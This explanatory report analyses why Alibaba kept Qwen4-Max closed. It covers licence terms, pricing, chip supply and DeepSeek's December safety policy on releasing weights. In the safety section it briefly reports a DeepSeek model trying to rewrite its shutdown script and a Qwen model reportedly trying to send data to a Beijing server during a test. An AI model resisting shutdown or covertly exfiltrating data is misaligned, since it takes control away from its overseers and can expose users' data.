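Alibaba's own scores give an idea of what it held back in November. On DeepSWE v1.1, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6, about 19 points below Qwen4-Max and five below the small Qwen4-35B-A3B. On NL2Repo, it scored 55.9, about four points above the small model. Alibaba may have changed its test settings between August and December, so the small differences mean little. But in at least some coding work, December's open Qwen4-35B-A3B seems about as good as Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship from four months earlier.

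### Flagship releases since July 2026

The table counts the days from a model's launch as a product, not from a preview, and shows open cases up to 5 December.

| Model and maker | Launch | Parameters, total and active | Weights | Licence | Days from launch to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 17 July | 2.8 trillion, 103 billion | public since 27 July | Kimi K3 License | 10 |
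| Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | 3 August | 2.4 trillion, 95 billion | public since 12 August, text only | Qwen3.8-Max License | 9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI | 23 October | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | public by 5 November | described as open before release | 12 or 13 |
| Qwen4-Max, Alibaba | 16 November | 2.4 trillion, 71 billion | closed, no release promised | none | 19 so far |
| GLM-5.4, Zhipu | 23 November | – | closed at launch, release planned | – | pending |
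| M4, MiniMax | 3 December | 2.74 trillion, 66 billion | closed, release planned | – | 2 so far |

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, has the most consistent record. It unveiled K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It released them on time as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more training after the initial text-prediction stage. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported its launch on 23 October. In the Kimi launch post, Moonshot promised the full weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were available. Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro the first model of the K3.1 series, so comparisons that list a "Kimi K3.1"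 probably mean this model.

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, offers new models first to subscribers of its coding service. It did this in August with GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, and on 23 November with GLM-5.4. It planned to put the GLM-5.3 weights on Hugging Face soon after the August release. According to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), Zhipu would open the GLM-5.4 API after a safety evaluation and planned to release the weights "in a responsible way". It also announced that a much larger model would follow soon.

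Zhipu launched both GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 with closed weights and planned to open them later, but the press described the launches in opposite terms. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) calls GLM-5.3 "open-source", although its weights were not yet available. Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026) emphasises that GLM-5.4's weights were closed. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that Zhipu had changed its policy between August and November.

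MiniMax's M4 is in a similar position. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) gives its size, and 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reports that MiniMax plans to open it within weeks. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* adds that the company first wants to complete internal and external safety evaluations. MiniMax's launch post already places M4 at the frontier of "open-source models", but IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis classifies it as closed for now, which is correct until people can download it.

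Three other large developers are harder to classify:

- DeepSeek did much to make Chinese open models famous when it released R1 and its weights together in January 2025. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, names V4.1-Flash-1017 among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook in October. "Flash" usually denotes a smaller, faster model, so this one may not be DeepSeek's flagship, and its licence and release dates are unconfirmed.
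- Tencent launched Hy4 in early November, with vision and the ability to operate a computer. The status of its weights is also unconfirmed.
- ByteDance sold its main Doubao models only as a service in 2025, but opened a smaller one, Seed-OSS-36B, that August. This is close to what Alibaba has now done with Qwen4. It is not clear whether ByteDance treats its newest flagship the same way.

### Licences that restrict large companies

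Anyone can download Qwen4-35B-A3B and sell access to it under its Apache 2.0 licence. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max can also be downloaded, but their licences allow selling access only below certain revenue limits.

Moonshot introduced its conditions in stages. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, but added a clause requiring commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised the clause on a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display its maker's brand.

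K3's licence keeps the display rule and adds a restriction on companies that sell access to models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to a language model in a way that lets them meaningfully control its inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if two conditions hold:

1. The company or one of its affiliates runs such a service.
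2. The company and its affiliates together have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months.

Ordinary products that include the model as one feature don't count as a model service, and neither does forwarding requests to someone else's server. Internal use and use of K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners are exempt from both the agreement and the display rule.

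The revenue limit covers everything the group earns, including income unrelated to K3. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A group that runs a model service and exceeds the limit needs permission for any commercial use that isn't exempt, not just cloud hosting. That could include putting K3 into a shopping app.

Alibaba's licence for the open Qwen3.8-Max is similar, but its revenue limit is higher and it covers more kinds of business. According to 腾讯科技, a company needs Alibaba's permission for commercial use if it sells model access or an "AI work assistant" and its group revenue exceeds $50 million over 12 consecutive months. The display rule has the same thresholds as Moonshot's.

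The following examples show how the two licences differ. They assume that the companies have no affiliates or other relevant businesses.

| Company | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group with $2 billion in annual revenue, internal use only | free | free |
| Model host with $10 million | free | free |
| Model host with $30 million | needs an agreement | free |
| Maker of an office assistant with $60 million | free, if customers can't control the model directly | needs permission |
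| Consumer app with 150 million monthly users | must display the model's name | must display the model's name |

A very large company can use K3 internally without asking anyone, while a fairly small cloud host may have to negotiate. As the hospital example shows, some reports describe the licence's requirements too broadly. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026), for instance, says "businesses and other large-scale users" need commercial licences.

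MiniMax released an earlier model, M2.7, under a stricter licence. According to BestHub, it allows free use for personal development, self-hosted coding and non-profit or academic research, but restricts commercial use. MiniMax has promised to release M4's weights, but that doesn't settle whether companies could use the model commercially. Under terms like M2.7's, M4 would still count as an open-weight model, but companies couldn't simply build products on it as they can with Qwen4-35B-A3B.

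Researchers can still study the weights under these restrictions. The main effect is to reduce price competition between hosts, since fewer companies can offer the same model without paying its maker. The usual definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude particular kinds of business, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term for both K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

### Three ways to read the record

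Alibaba's choice can support quite different stories about Chinese AI, depending on which releases one compares it with.

| Reading | Cases that fit | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs are closing their best models | Qwen4-Max; GLM-5.4 and M4 at launch | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba is an exception | Qwen4-Max, beside both Kimi models; GLM-5.4 and M4 if their makers open them | Qwen3.8-Max; ByteDance's 2025 flagships |
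| Flagship weights come late, not never | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro; so far also GLM-5.4 and M4 | all Max models before Qwen3.8; possibly Qwen4-Max |

Alibaba's record is weak evidence that Chinese labs are closing their best models. Such a trend would require labs that used to open their flagships to have stopped. Alibaba opened one Max model and then returned to its older practice of keeping Max models closed, which is weak evidence of a trend even within Alibaba. Zhipu and MiniMax would be better evidence if they broke their promises, but it is too early to say that they have.

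Of the four Chinese flagships for which IT之家 reports FrontierCode-AA 2.0 scores, only K3.1 Pro has weights that are known to be public. It scores lowest, at 25%, behind M4 at 33%, GLM-5.4 at 28% and Qwen4-Max at 26%. But on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which measures overall performance, K3.1 Pro ties with M4 at 47, four points above Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max. It also beats M4 by 68% to 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

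The comparison also depends on its date. K3 would have counted as closed on 20 July and as open a week later. When several companies launch flagships within three weeks and release weights only after a delay, a comparison made soon after launch can count a model as closed even if its weights are released later.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that some labs now give away less than they used to. Moonshot released K2's weights at launch in 2025 and asked only the makers of the largest products to display its name. It released K3's weights ten days after launch and added the restriction on hosts, and it waited slightly longer with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for many Qwen3 models and a more restrictive licence for its only open Max model.

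**Alibaba is an exception.** Qwen4-Max is the only model in the release table whose maker has neither published the weights nor promised to. The table supports this reading for recent months, but it covers only four companies, and one of them made all the confirmed releases that weren't Alibaba's. ByteDance, another large Chinese company, also kept its best models as a service in 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance both have a cloud business and Moonshot doesn't, but two cases aren't enough to establish that this explains the difference.

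Moonshot generally releases its flagship weights some time after the model itself, and Alibaba did the same in August. But Alibaba's older Max models have stayed closed too long to count as merely late releases. Qwen2.5-Max came out in January 2025 and was still closed about a year and a half later, when Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max.

The maker's announcement is a better guide to what happens next than any of these readings. Before each of the three confirmed releases, the company named a date or a week and then released the weights on schedule or within a day of it. Alibaba has announced no such release for Qwen4-Max, and the 19 days since its launch are longer than any of the three delays. A release is still possible, but past practice gives little reason to expect one soon.

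GLM-5.4 and M4 fall between these cases. Their makers have said they will release the weights but have given no exact date, and MiniMax has made its release depend on the results of safety tests. By 5 December, GLM-5.4 had been on sale for 12 days and M4 for two, so neither is late by Moonshot's standard. If both are still closed in the spring, it will be much easier to argue that Chinese labs are closing their best models.

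### How widely people use Chinese open models

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to mid-2026, more than any other country's, according to platform data reported by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua also cites the newspaper *People's Daily*, which counted more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models by late July.

In August, according to eWeek, Alibaba said it had released more than 460 Qwen models, which had been downloaded more than 3 billion times from Hugging Face and ModelScope. Qwen accounts for roughly three in ten downloads if the two totals count them the same way, which is uncertain. Hugging Face data from March also showed more user-made variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined.

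Singapore's state-backed AI programme built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek.

Download figures are a poor guide to flagships, however. One person may download a model many times, automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and most people can only run small models. A copy of Qwen's page for the open Qwen3.8-Max showed 978 downloads in a month, although the copy may date from the model's first days. Even compressed to four bits per weight, the model needs a full server of data-centre cards.

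Alibaba could therefore keep every future Max model closed and still hold most of its share of downloads, as long as it kept releasing open models like Qwen4-35B-A3B. For the same reason, the 41% figure isn't evidence that China's best models are open. It also predates both Qwen4 models, so it doesn't measure how developers responded to the split between open and closed models.

### What analysts made of the trend

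The most detailed comments from named analysts date from July and concern Kimi K3, so they address open weights in general rather than Qwen4-Max. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that a company short of computing power can spread its model further by letting others host it, because "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other firms have built. Moonshot had just stopped taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all.

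Moonshot published K3's licence after Chan spoke, and its terms complicate the argument. Outside hosts can still add capacity, but most must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. According to ChinaTechNews, The New York Times saw these terms as a shift in a Chinese industry that had mostly used open models to gain reach. On that view, the shift began four months before Qwen4-Max with K3, whose weights anyone can download.

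Alibaba may gain less from opening a flagship than Moonshot does, because it already has its own data centres and cloud customers and so needs other companies' servers less. This is an inference from Chan's argument, which Chan did not apply to Alibaba.

James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, was more cautious about the future of Chinese open models, telling Krywko that new ones might come from the big players "and not from Alibaba or the Kimi people". Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, which is consistent with that possibility, but it released a strong small model 18 days later, so it hasn't left the field.

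Alibaba's launch post gave no reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed, and its release record doesn't show one. Alibaba could have made the same releases to protect its API sales, to make the best use of scarce chips or to limit misuse.

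## Prices, revenue and computing supply as reasons for the split

Alibaba has a good commercial reason to give away a small model and sell a large one. It charges so little for a job on Qwen4-35B-A3B that it loses hardly any revenue when somebody else hosts the model. The same job on Qwen4-Max brings in about 18 times as much revenue. But Alibaba's decision to open its flagship in August weakens this explanation, because it had much the same reason to keep that model closed. Alibaba hasn't given its reasons, so the explanations below are inferences from prices, accounts and the supply of chips.

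### What one job costs on each model

Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens through the API, as Stan reports. For the small model, 智东西 gives 0.4 yuan for input and 2.4 yuan for output. Suppose a coding agent reads a million tokens in the course of a job and writes 200,000. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the job costs:

| | Qwen4-Max | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
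| 1 million input tokens | $1.50 | 0.40 yuan |
| 200,000 output tokens | $0.90 | 0.48 yuan |
| **Total** | **$2.40** | **0.88 yuan, or about $0.13** |

Alibaba apparently doesn't charge foreign customers more for Max, which would have made it misleading to compare a dollar price with a Chinese one. Alibaba puts the average cost of a task on its Work360 test at $1.67, and TechNode gives the same figure as 11.16 yuan, a conversion at almost exactly the market exchange rate.

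The small model's price for cached input, which the server has recently processed, is 0.02 yuan per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate. If 900,000 of the job's input tokens came from the cache, the total cost would fall to 0.54 yuan, nearly all of it for output.

Alibaba does not appear to use Max's closed status to charge monopoly prices. Max uses about 24 times as many parameters per token as Qwen4-35B-A3B, and it costs 25 times as much for input but only 13 times as much for output. Active parameters are only a rough guide to the cost of serving a model, because a very large model also needs many chips linked together. Alibaba also cut its API prices when it launched Max.

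The small model's price is close to what competitors charge. Tencent's Hy4 flash, which has 12 billion active parameters, costs 0.5 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). The same job would cost 0.90 yuan on Hy4 flash, 0.02 yuan more than on Qwen4-35B-A3B. With alternatives at that price, Alibaba could hardly have charged much more for the small model even if it had kept the weights private.

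### How rival hosts can undercut the maker

The maker of a flagship model pays a large training cost once, before it sells anything, and then pays to serve the model for every job. The maker of a closed model is its only seller, so it can set a price above the serving cost and use the difference to pay for training. If the weights are free to use, another cloud company can offer the same model without having paid to train it.

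Alibaba doesn't publish its serving costs, but suppose, for illustration, that the $2.40 job on Max costs $1.50 to serve. Alibaba then has 90 cents left for training and profit. A rival with the same serving cost could charge $1.80 and still make 30 cents. Alibaba would have to match that price, and lose two-thirds of its margin, or lose customers. Some customers would stay for convenience or for features that only Alibaba offers, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

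With the small model, the same competition costs Alibaba much less, because the whole price of the job is 13 cents and the margin must be smaller than that. In return, developers learn Alibaba's prompts and tools on a free model, and Alibaba can hope that they will pay for Max when a task is too hard for the small one. People who run the small model on their own computers also don't use Alibaba's servers, which helps because the company is short of chips.

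How well this works depends on how many users later pay, and Alibaba gives no number in its published results or launch posts. A developer who outgrows the small model can switch to Claude or Kimi almost as easily as to Max. The small model may also be good enough to take sales from Max. If both models used the same number of tokens, each solved task would cost about $3.17 with Max and $0.21 with the small model, based on Alibaba's DeepSWE scores. But Inkling 2 Mini, which has a similar cost per benchmark task, had already put some of Max's sales at risk.

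A more serious problem with the argument about rival hosts is that a maker can restrict hosting without keeping the weights closed. Under the licence for the open Qwen3.8-Max, larger companies that sell model access already need Alibaba's permission. Alibaba could have released Qwen4-Max under the same terms and kept the big cloud platforms from undercutting it. Small hosts could still have competed, and large companies could have run the model internally without paying. The lost revenue may have been enough to matter, but it would have been much less than under a completely free release.

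### Alibaba's cloud and AI accounts

Alibaba published its results for July to September on 19 November. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, gives these figures:

| July to September 2026 | Billion yuan | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | 271.5 | up 10% |
| Cloud revenue | 61.0 | up 53% |
| AI products within cloud | 17.9 | more than doubled |
| Adjusted cloud profit | 8.8 | up 121% |
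| Revenue of the AI lab and apps | 4.4 | up 51% |
| Adjusted loss of the AI lab and apps | 10.5 | loss of 3.4 |
| Capital spending | 50.5 | up 60% |

AI products now account for 29% of cloud revenue. At the September quarter's pace, they would bring in about $10.7 billion a year, which fits the company's forecast, reported by Global Times, that annual AI revenue will pass $10 billion. The cloud business had a profit margin of 14.5%, according to *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%* (陈, 2026).

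The business that develops Qwen, which includes the model lab, the Qwen consumer app and the office product, lost more than the cloud business made in profit. Alibaba attributes the bigger loss to spending on AI development and the cost of running the Qwen app. Alibaba's online shops, which made 38.9 billion yuan, paid for much of this.

A lab that loses 10.5 billion yuan in three months has an obvious motive to charge for its best model. But at $2.40 per job, Max would have to run about 650 million jobs a quarter, or seven million a day, for its revenue to equal that loss, not counting the cost of serving them.

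None of these figures include sales of Qwen4-Max, because the quarter ended almost seven weeks before the model became generally available. 饶, however, lists it among the September releases. Alibaba's reporting categories are also too broad to show how much it earns from selling Qwen through the API. AI cloud revenue includes computing that other AI labs rent to train and run their own models, so it can grow quickly even if few customers pay for Qwen.

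The number of Token Plan subscribers would measure demand more directly, but 饶's and 陈's accounts of the results don't include it.

### What executives said on the November call

On the earnings call that evening, chief executive Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) talked mainly about chips, growth and cash. He said AI computing was still in short supply worldwide and would be especially scarce in China over the next two years, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求* (2026). He expected the cloud business's growth to slow from 53% to between 30 and 45% in the next financial year, then return to more than 50% in 2028.

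饶's and 东方财富网's reports on the call do not mention open source or Qwen4-Max's weights. Executives may have discussed either in a part the reporters left out. Alibaba's clearest recent statement on open models is therefore still the promise of smaller Qwen4 releases in its launch post, which the company has begun to keep.

In August, Wu said that spending on AI computing would pay for itself within three years, and perhaps eventually within two, according to 界面新闻's *阿里吴泳铭：AI算力Capex投资回报确定性非常高* (2026). In November, chief financial officer Xu Hong promised to improve the return on capital and to make free cash flow, the cash left after investment, positive again as early as possible. It was negative 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter.

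These targets give Alibaba a reason to earn as much as it can from each chip, but they don't by themselves favour closed weights. Alibaba could sell access to Max, or it could rent the chip to another company, which might use it to run an open model.

### T-Head chips and the US rule of 19 November

Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips and sells them under the name Zhenwu. Alibaba plans to use these chips to offer Qwen4-35B-A3B at large scale on its own AI platform, according to 智东西. In August, Alibaba began renting out machines that link many Zhenwu M890 chips and can run models with more than two trillion parameters. These machines are large enough for Qwen4-Max, but 饶 doesn't report which chips Alibaba uses for it.

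The next chip, the V900, is three times as fast as the M890, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026). Alibaba expects to start selling it in the first quarter of 2027. Wu also told investors that the next generation of Qwen was already training on T-Head chips, so Alibaba depends on them to develop models as well as serve customers.

T-Head became more important on 19 November, the day of the call, because a new US export rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, now requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Before then, Chinese labs could rent foreign data centres and use Nvidia chips there without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

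Wu said the latest export controls made supply uncertain and would affect Alibaba's products next year, according to 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026). In September, Alibaba had planned to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, but Wu said it might now lower that goal. Alibaba expects most of its additional AI computing after 2027 to come from T-Head. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* adds that Alibaba will invest more actively in Chinese chips even if it spends less overall.

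The rule took effect three days after Max launched with closed weights. Alibaba may have expected the rule, but the shortage predated it. Wu said in September that tight supplies were limiting how fast Alibaba's cloud could add computing power.

### Which way a shortage pushes a lab

A chip shortage can be a reason for a lab to open its flagship model, because other companies can then use their own machines to serve customers the lab would have to turn away. Kyle Chan made this argument about Moonshot, and also told Krywko that the lab could keep selling its own API and subscriptions.

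Whether this pays depends on what the hosts owe the maker. Suppose customers want $D$ jobs and the maker has computers for only $K$ of them. It charges $p$ for a job that costs $c$ to serve. With closed weights, it earns

$$K(p-c)$$

Now suppose it releases the weights and charges every host a fee $r$ per job. If the hosts have the same serving cost and compete until they make no profit, the price falls to $c+r$. The maker then earns $r$ on every job, either as its own margin or as a fee. Opening earns more if

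$$r > \frac{K}{D}(p-c)$$

In the invented example, $p-c$ was 90 cents. If the maker can serve only 60% of the demand, a fee above 54 cents makes opening the better choice. If it can serve everyone, it would need a fee above 90 cents and has nothing to gain from opening. With a free licence, $r$ is zero, and the maker can benefit only in other ways, such as reputation or later sales.

So a computing shortage should push a lab towards open weights with paid hosting. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which restricts large hosts, fits this well. ChinaTechNews describes the licence as part of a wider attempt by Chinese AI companies to turn popularity into steady income. This is an observer's interpretation of Moonshot's decision, not Alibaba's.

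The example also assumes that other hosts have spare computers. If chips are scarce everywhere, as Wu says, opening the weights may add little capacity, especially in China. A closed lab can also raise its price until demand matches what it can serve. DeepSeek raised its API prices in August, according to Global Times, while Alibaba lowered the price of its flagship in November. This cut makes it less likely that Alibaba kept Max closed to charge more for scarce computing.

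If Morrison Foerster describes the US rule correctly, it strengthens Chan's argument. The rule makes it harder for Alibaba to rent advanced chips abroad, but it shouldn't stop a US cloud company from downloading open weights and serving its own American customers, because that doesn't supply computing power to a Chinese company. Open weights would then let Alibaba's model run on chips that Alibaba can no longer easily use.

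Alibaba has its own cloud and chips, so it probably has a higher $K/D$ than Moonshot and therefore less to gain from opening a model. Still, the computing shortage is at best a weak reason for keeping Max closed.

### Why August and November had different outcomes

Any commercial explanation has to account for both the open flagship in August and the closed one in November. The most recent completed quarter before each decision looked like this:

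| | Before August: April to June | Before November: July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 67.8 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan |
| Loss of the AI lab and apps | 13.9 billion yuan | 10.5 billion yuan |
| Growth in external cloud revenue | 45% | 64% |

The first growth figure comes from Alibaba's announcement of its June results (Alibaba, 2026). The group's profit fell 76% in that quarter, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026), but rose strongly in the next, partly because of investment gains.

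The figures don't support the idea that sudden financial pressure led Alibaba to close its flagship. It opened the model in August, when its losses and spending were higher, and kept the next one closed after its finances had improved. However, two quarters is a short period, and a company may plan a release long before it sees the latest accounts.

The threat from rival hosts also hardly changed between August and November. Both flagships have 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba could have reused its restrictive licence. Computing capacity was short in both months, and by November a further restriction was about to take effect. If Alibaba opened its flagship in August because of a shortage, it had the same reason to open the next one in November.

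T-Head's progress may be the best commercial explanation for the change. Wu said in November that Alibaba's work on Chinese computing had gone better than expected, and the large M890 machines had become available to customers only in August. With more chips of its own, Alibaba could serve a larger share of demand and had less to gain from outside hosts. But Wu also expected the shortage in China to last another two years, so the improvement may have been too small to explain the change.

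If Qwen3.8-Max customers moved from Alibaba's API to cheaper hosts after 12 August, or if few hosts paid for a licence, Alibaba would also have had good reason to keep Qwen4-Max closed. It could equally have decided that Max was a more valuable product or that open weights posed too great a safety risk, but it has not confirmed any of these explanations.

The most useful evidence would be Qwen3.8-Max's API sales before and after its weights came out, together with Alibaba's income from licences to host it. If Alibaba published these figures, outsiders could see whether opening a flagship had cost it money.

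## Safety policies and government rules on releasing weights

Alibaba may also have kept Qwen4-Max closed for safety reasons. It announced new safety measures when it launched the model, but it hasn't given any reason for withholding the weights. On 3 December, the day before Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, another Chinese lab, DeepSeek, published safety rules under which it may sell access to a model but withhold its weights.

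### Why a download is harder to control than an API

Every request to Qwen4-Max passes through Alibaba's servers, where Alibaba can use filters to block dangerous requests and answers. *Model Governance*, Alibaba's page of general rules for Qwen, forbids uses such as fraud, promoting terrorism and collecting people's data without permission. Alibaba enforces these rules with automated checks, human review and reports from users, and it can suspend customers who break them. None of these measures work on a copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B running on someone else's computer, and the model's Apache 2.0 licence has no list of forbidden uses.

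A release is also permanent, because Alibaba can't delete other people's copies of the small model or stop them from sharing those copies. It could change Max or switch it off the same day if it learned that the model was helping people build weapons. Copies also cross borders easily. Many Chinese labs built their first language models on Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

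DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. The model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get these filters. This is one behaviour of one model, so filters could have a much larger or smaller effect on other risks.

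Safety training is included in released weights because it changes the weights themselves, but users can undo it with more training. In October, the company Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B from which it had removed political censorship, according to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Many people will welcome that change, but anyone with the weights can try to remove a model's refusal to help with a nerve agent in a similar way.

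### What Alibaba did for Qwen4

Stan reports that when Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had removed training data meant to strengthen the model's cyberattack skills but kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws. Alibaba said it had also added safety training to reduce the risk that people use the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Attack data is hard to separate from defence data, because engineers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. By removing attack data, Alibaba may have made the model worse at later steps, such as writing a program that exploits the flaw, but a model that is good at finding flaws is still useful to both sides. Alibaba has published no test results showing how much attack skill remains.

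Both measures are applied during training, so they would still protect Max if Alibaba released its weights. Restoring missing knowledge is usually harder than removing a refusal, because someone has to collect the data and train the model on it. Alibaba's work on Max is therefore weak evidence that it plans to keep the model closed, since a lab that relied on server-side controls for safety would have less need to clean the training data.

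It is unclear whether Alibaba also filtered the small model's training data. It promised in November that the smaller models would use the same generation of training techniques, which may include the filtered data. But news reports and summaries of the small model's card focus on its architecture, speed and software, and Alibaba's launch statements on safety are about Max. Filtering the data matters more for an open model, because Alibaba can't add a filter after release.

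Stan connects the new measures with scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send data to an Alibaba server in Beijing during a security test. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

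DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers both ways the company distributes models, as downloadable weights and through its website and API. DeepSeek approves the two separately, so a model ready for the API doesn't automatically qualify for download.

DeepSeek also restates its commitment to open weights. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the company says open weights speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and let organisations keep their data on their own machines. It also argues that defenders can adapt open models to their needs and so depend less on any single closed system.

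The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, which AI can make easier for people with little skill.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, such as help with designing a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception on a large scale.
- **Loss of control**, when people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, gives self-replication, deception and seeking power as examples.

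In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. The second question separates a model that can deceive people from one that does, a distinction that *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) takes from the policy. The third question is the hardest to satisfy for a downloadable model. DeepSeek therefore turns off its server filters when it tests any model it wants to release openly, to see what an outside user would get.

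It then assigns a level by comparing the model with others. Let $c_d$ be the model's capability in risk area $d$, $o_d$ that of the strongest open-weight model, and $f_d$ that of the leading models available only through a controlled service. In symbols, the levels are

$$\text{L1: } c_d < o_d \qquad \text{L2: } o_d \le c_d < f_d \qquad \text{L3: } c_d \ge f_d$$

| Level | Conditions for releasing the weights |
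|---|---|
| L1 | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, applies its safeguards strictly, completes the test without filters, considers a release in stages, and gets the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

In its red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares the risk that remains after all safeguards with its red line, the level of risk it won't accept. Separately, it estimates the risk of each harm it has identified. It records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much risk this release would add, both alone and together with other releases. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after someone downloads the weights, which favours changes to the model over filters.

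If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek may pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek could still sell access to the same model through its API if the model passes that separate review.

The levels apply to each area separately. DeepSeek doesn't use an overall benchmark ranking to set the level, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model scores 80 on cyberattacks and 30 in each of the three other areas, while the strongest open model scores 50 everywhere and the leading closed model 70. The new model's average is 42.5, below the open model's, but it is at L3 for cyberattacks.

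DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, the teams that test models must be independent of those that manage releases. That helps, but the people who approve a release still work for the company that wants to publish it. 刘 similarly doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with business.

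DeepSeek plans to publish a statement in each new model's card that names the risks it assessed, summarises the results and explains the decision to release. Outsiders will be able to check some of this, but DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin at L3. It also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so two committees could reach different decisions from the same results.

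Comparing a model with others makes sense because one more release adds little to what a criminal can do if a stronger model is already available for download. But $o_d$ rises whenever any lab releases a more capable open model, so a model at L2 may fall to L1 without having become any safer. Small additions from several labs could also add up to a large one. DeepSeek's risk estimates have to record the cumulative contribution to each harm, which should make such a build-up easier to notice.

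### The two Qwen4 models under DeepSeek's levels

The table uses published scores to illustrate how the levels in DeepSeek's policy work. It takes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open model and shows the level each Qwen4 model would have if a single test decided it. The policy doesn't bind Alibaba, and the scores don't measure the four risk areas.

| Test | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
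| Intelligence Index | L1: 25, against Kimi's 47 | L1: 43, against Kimi's 47 |
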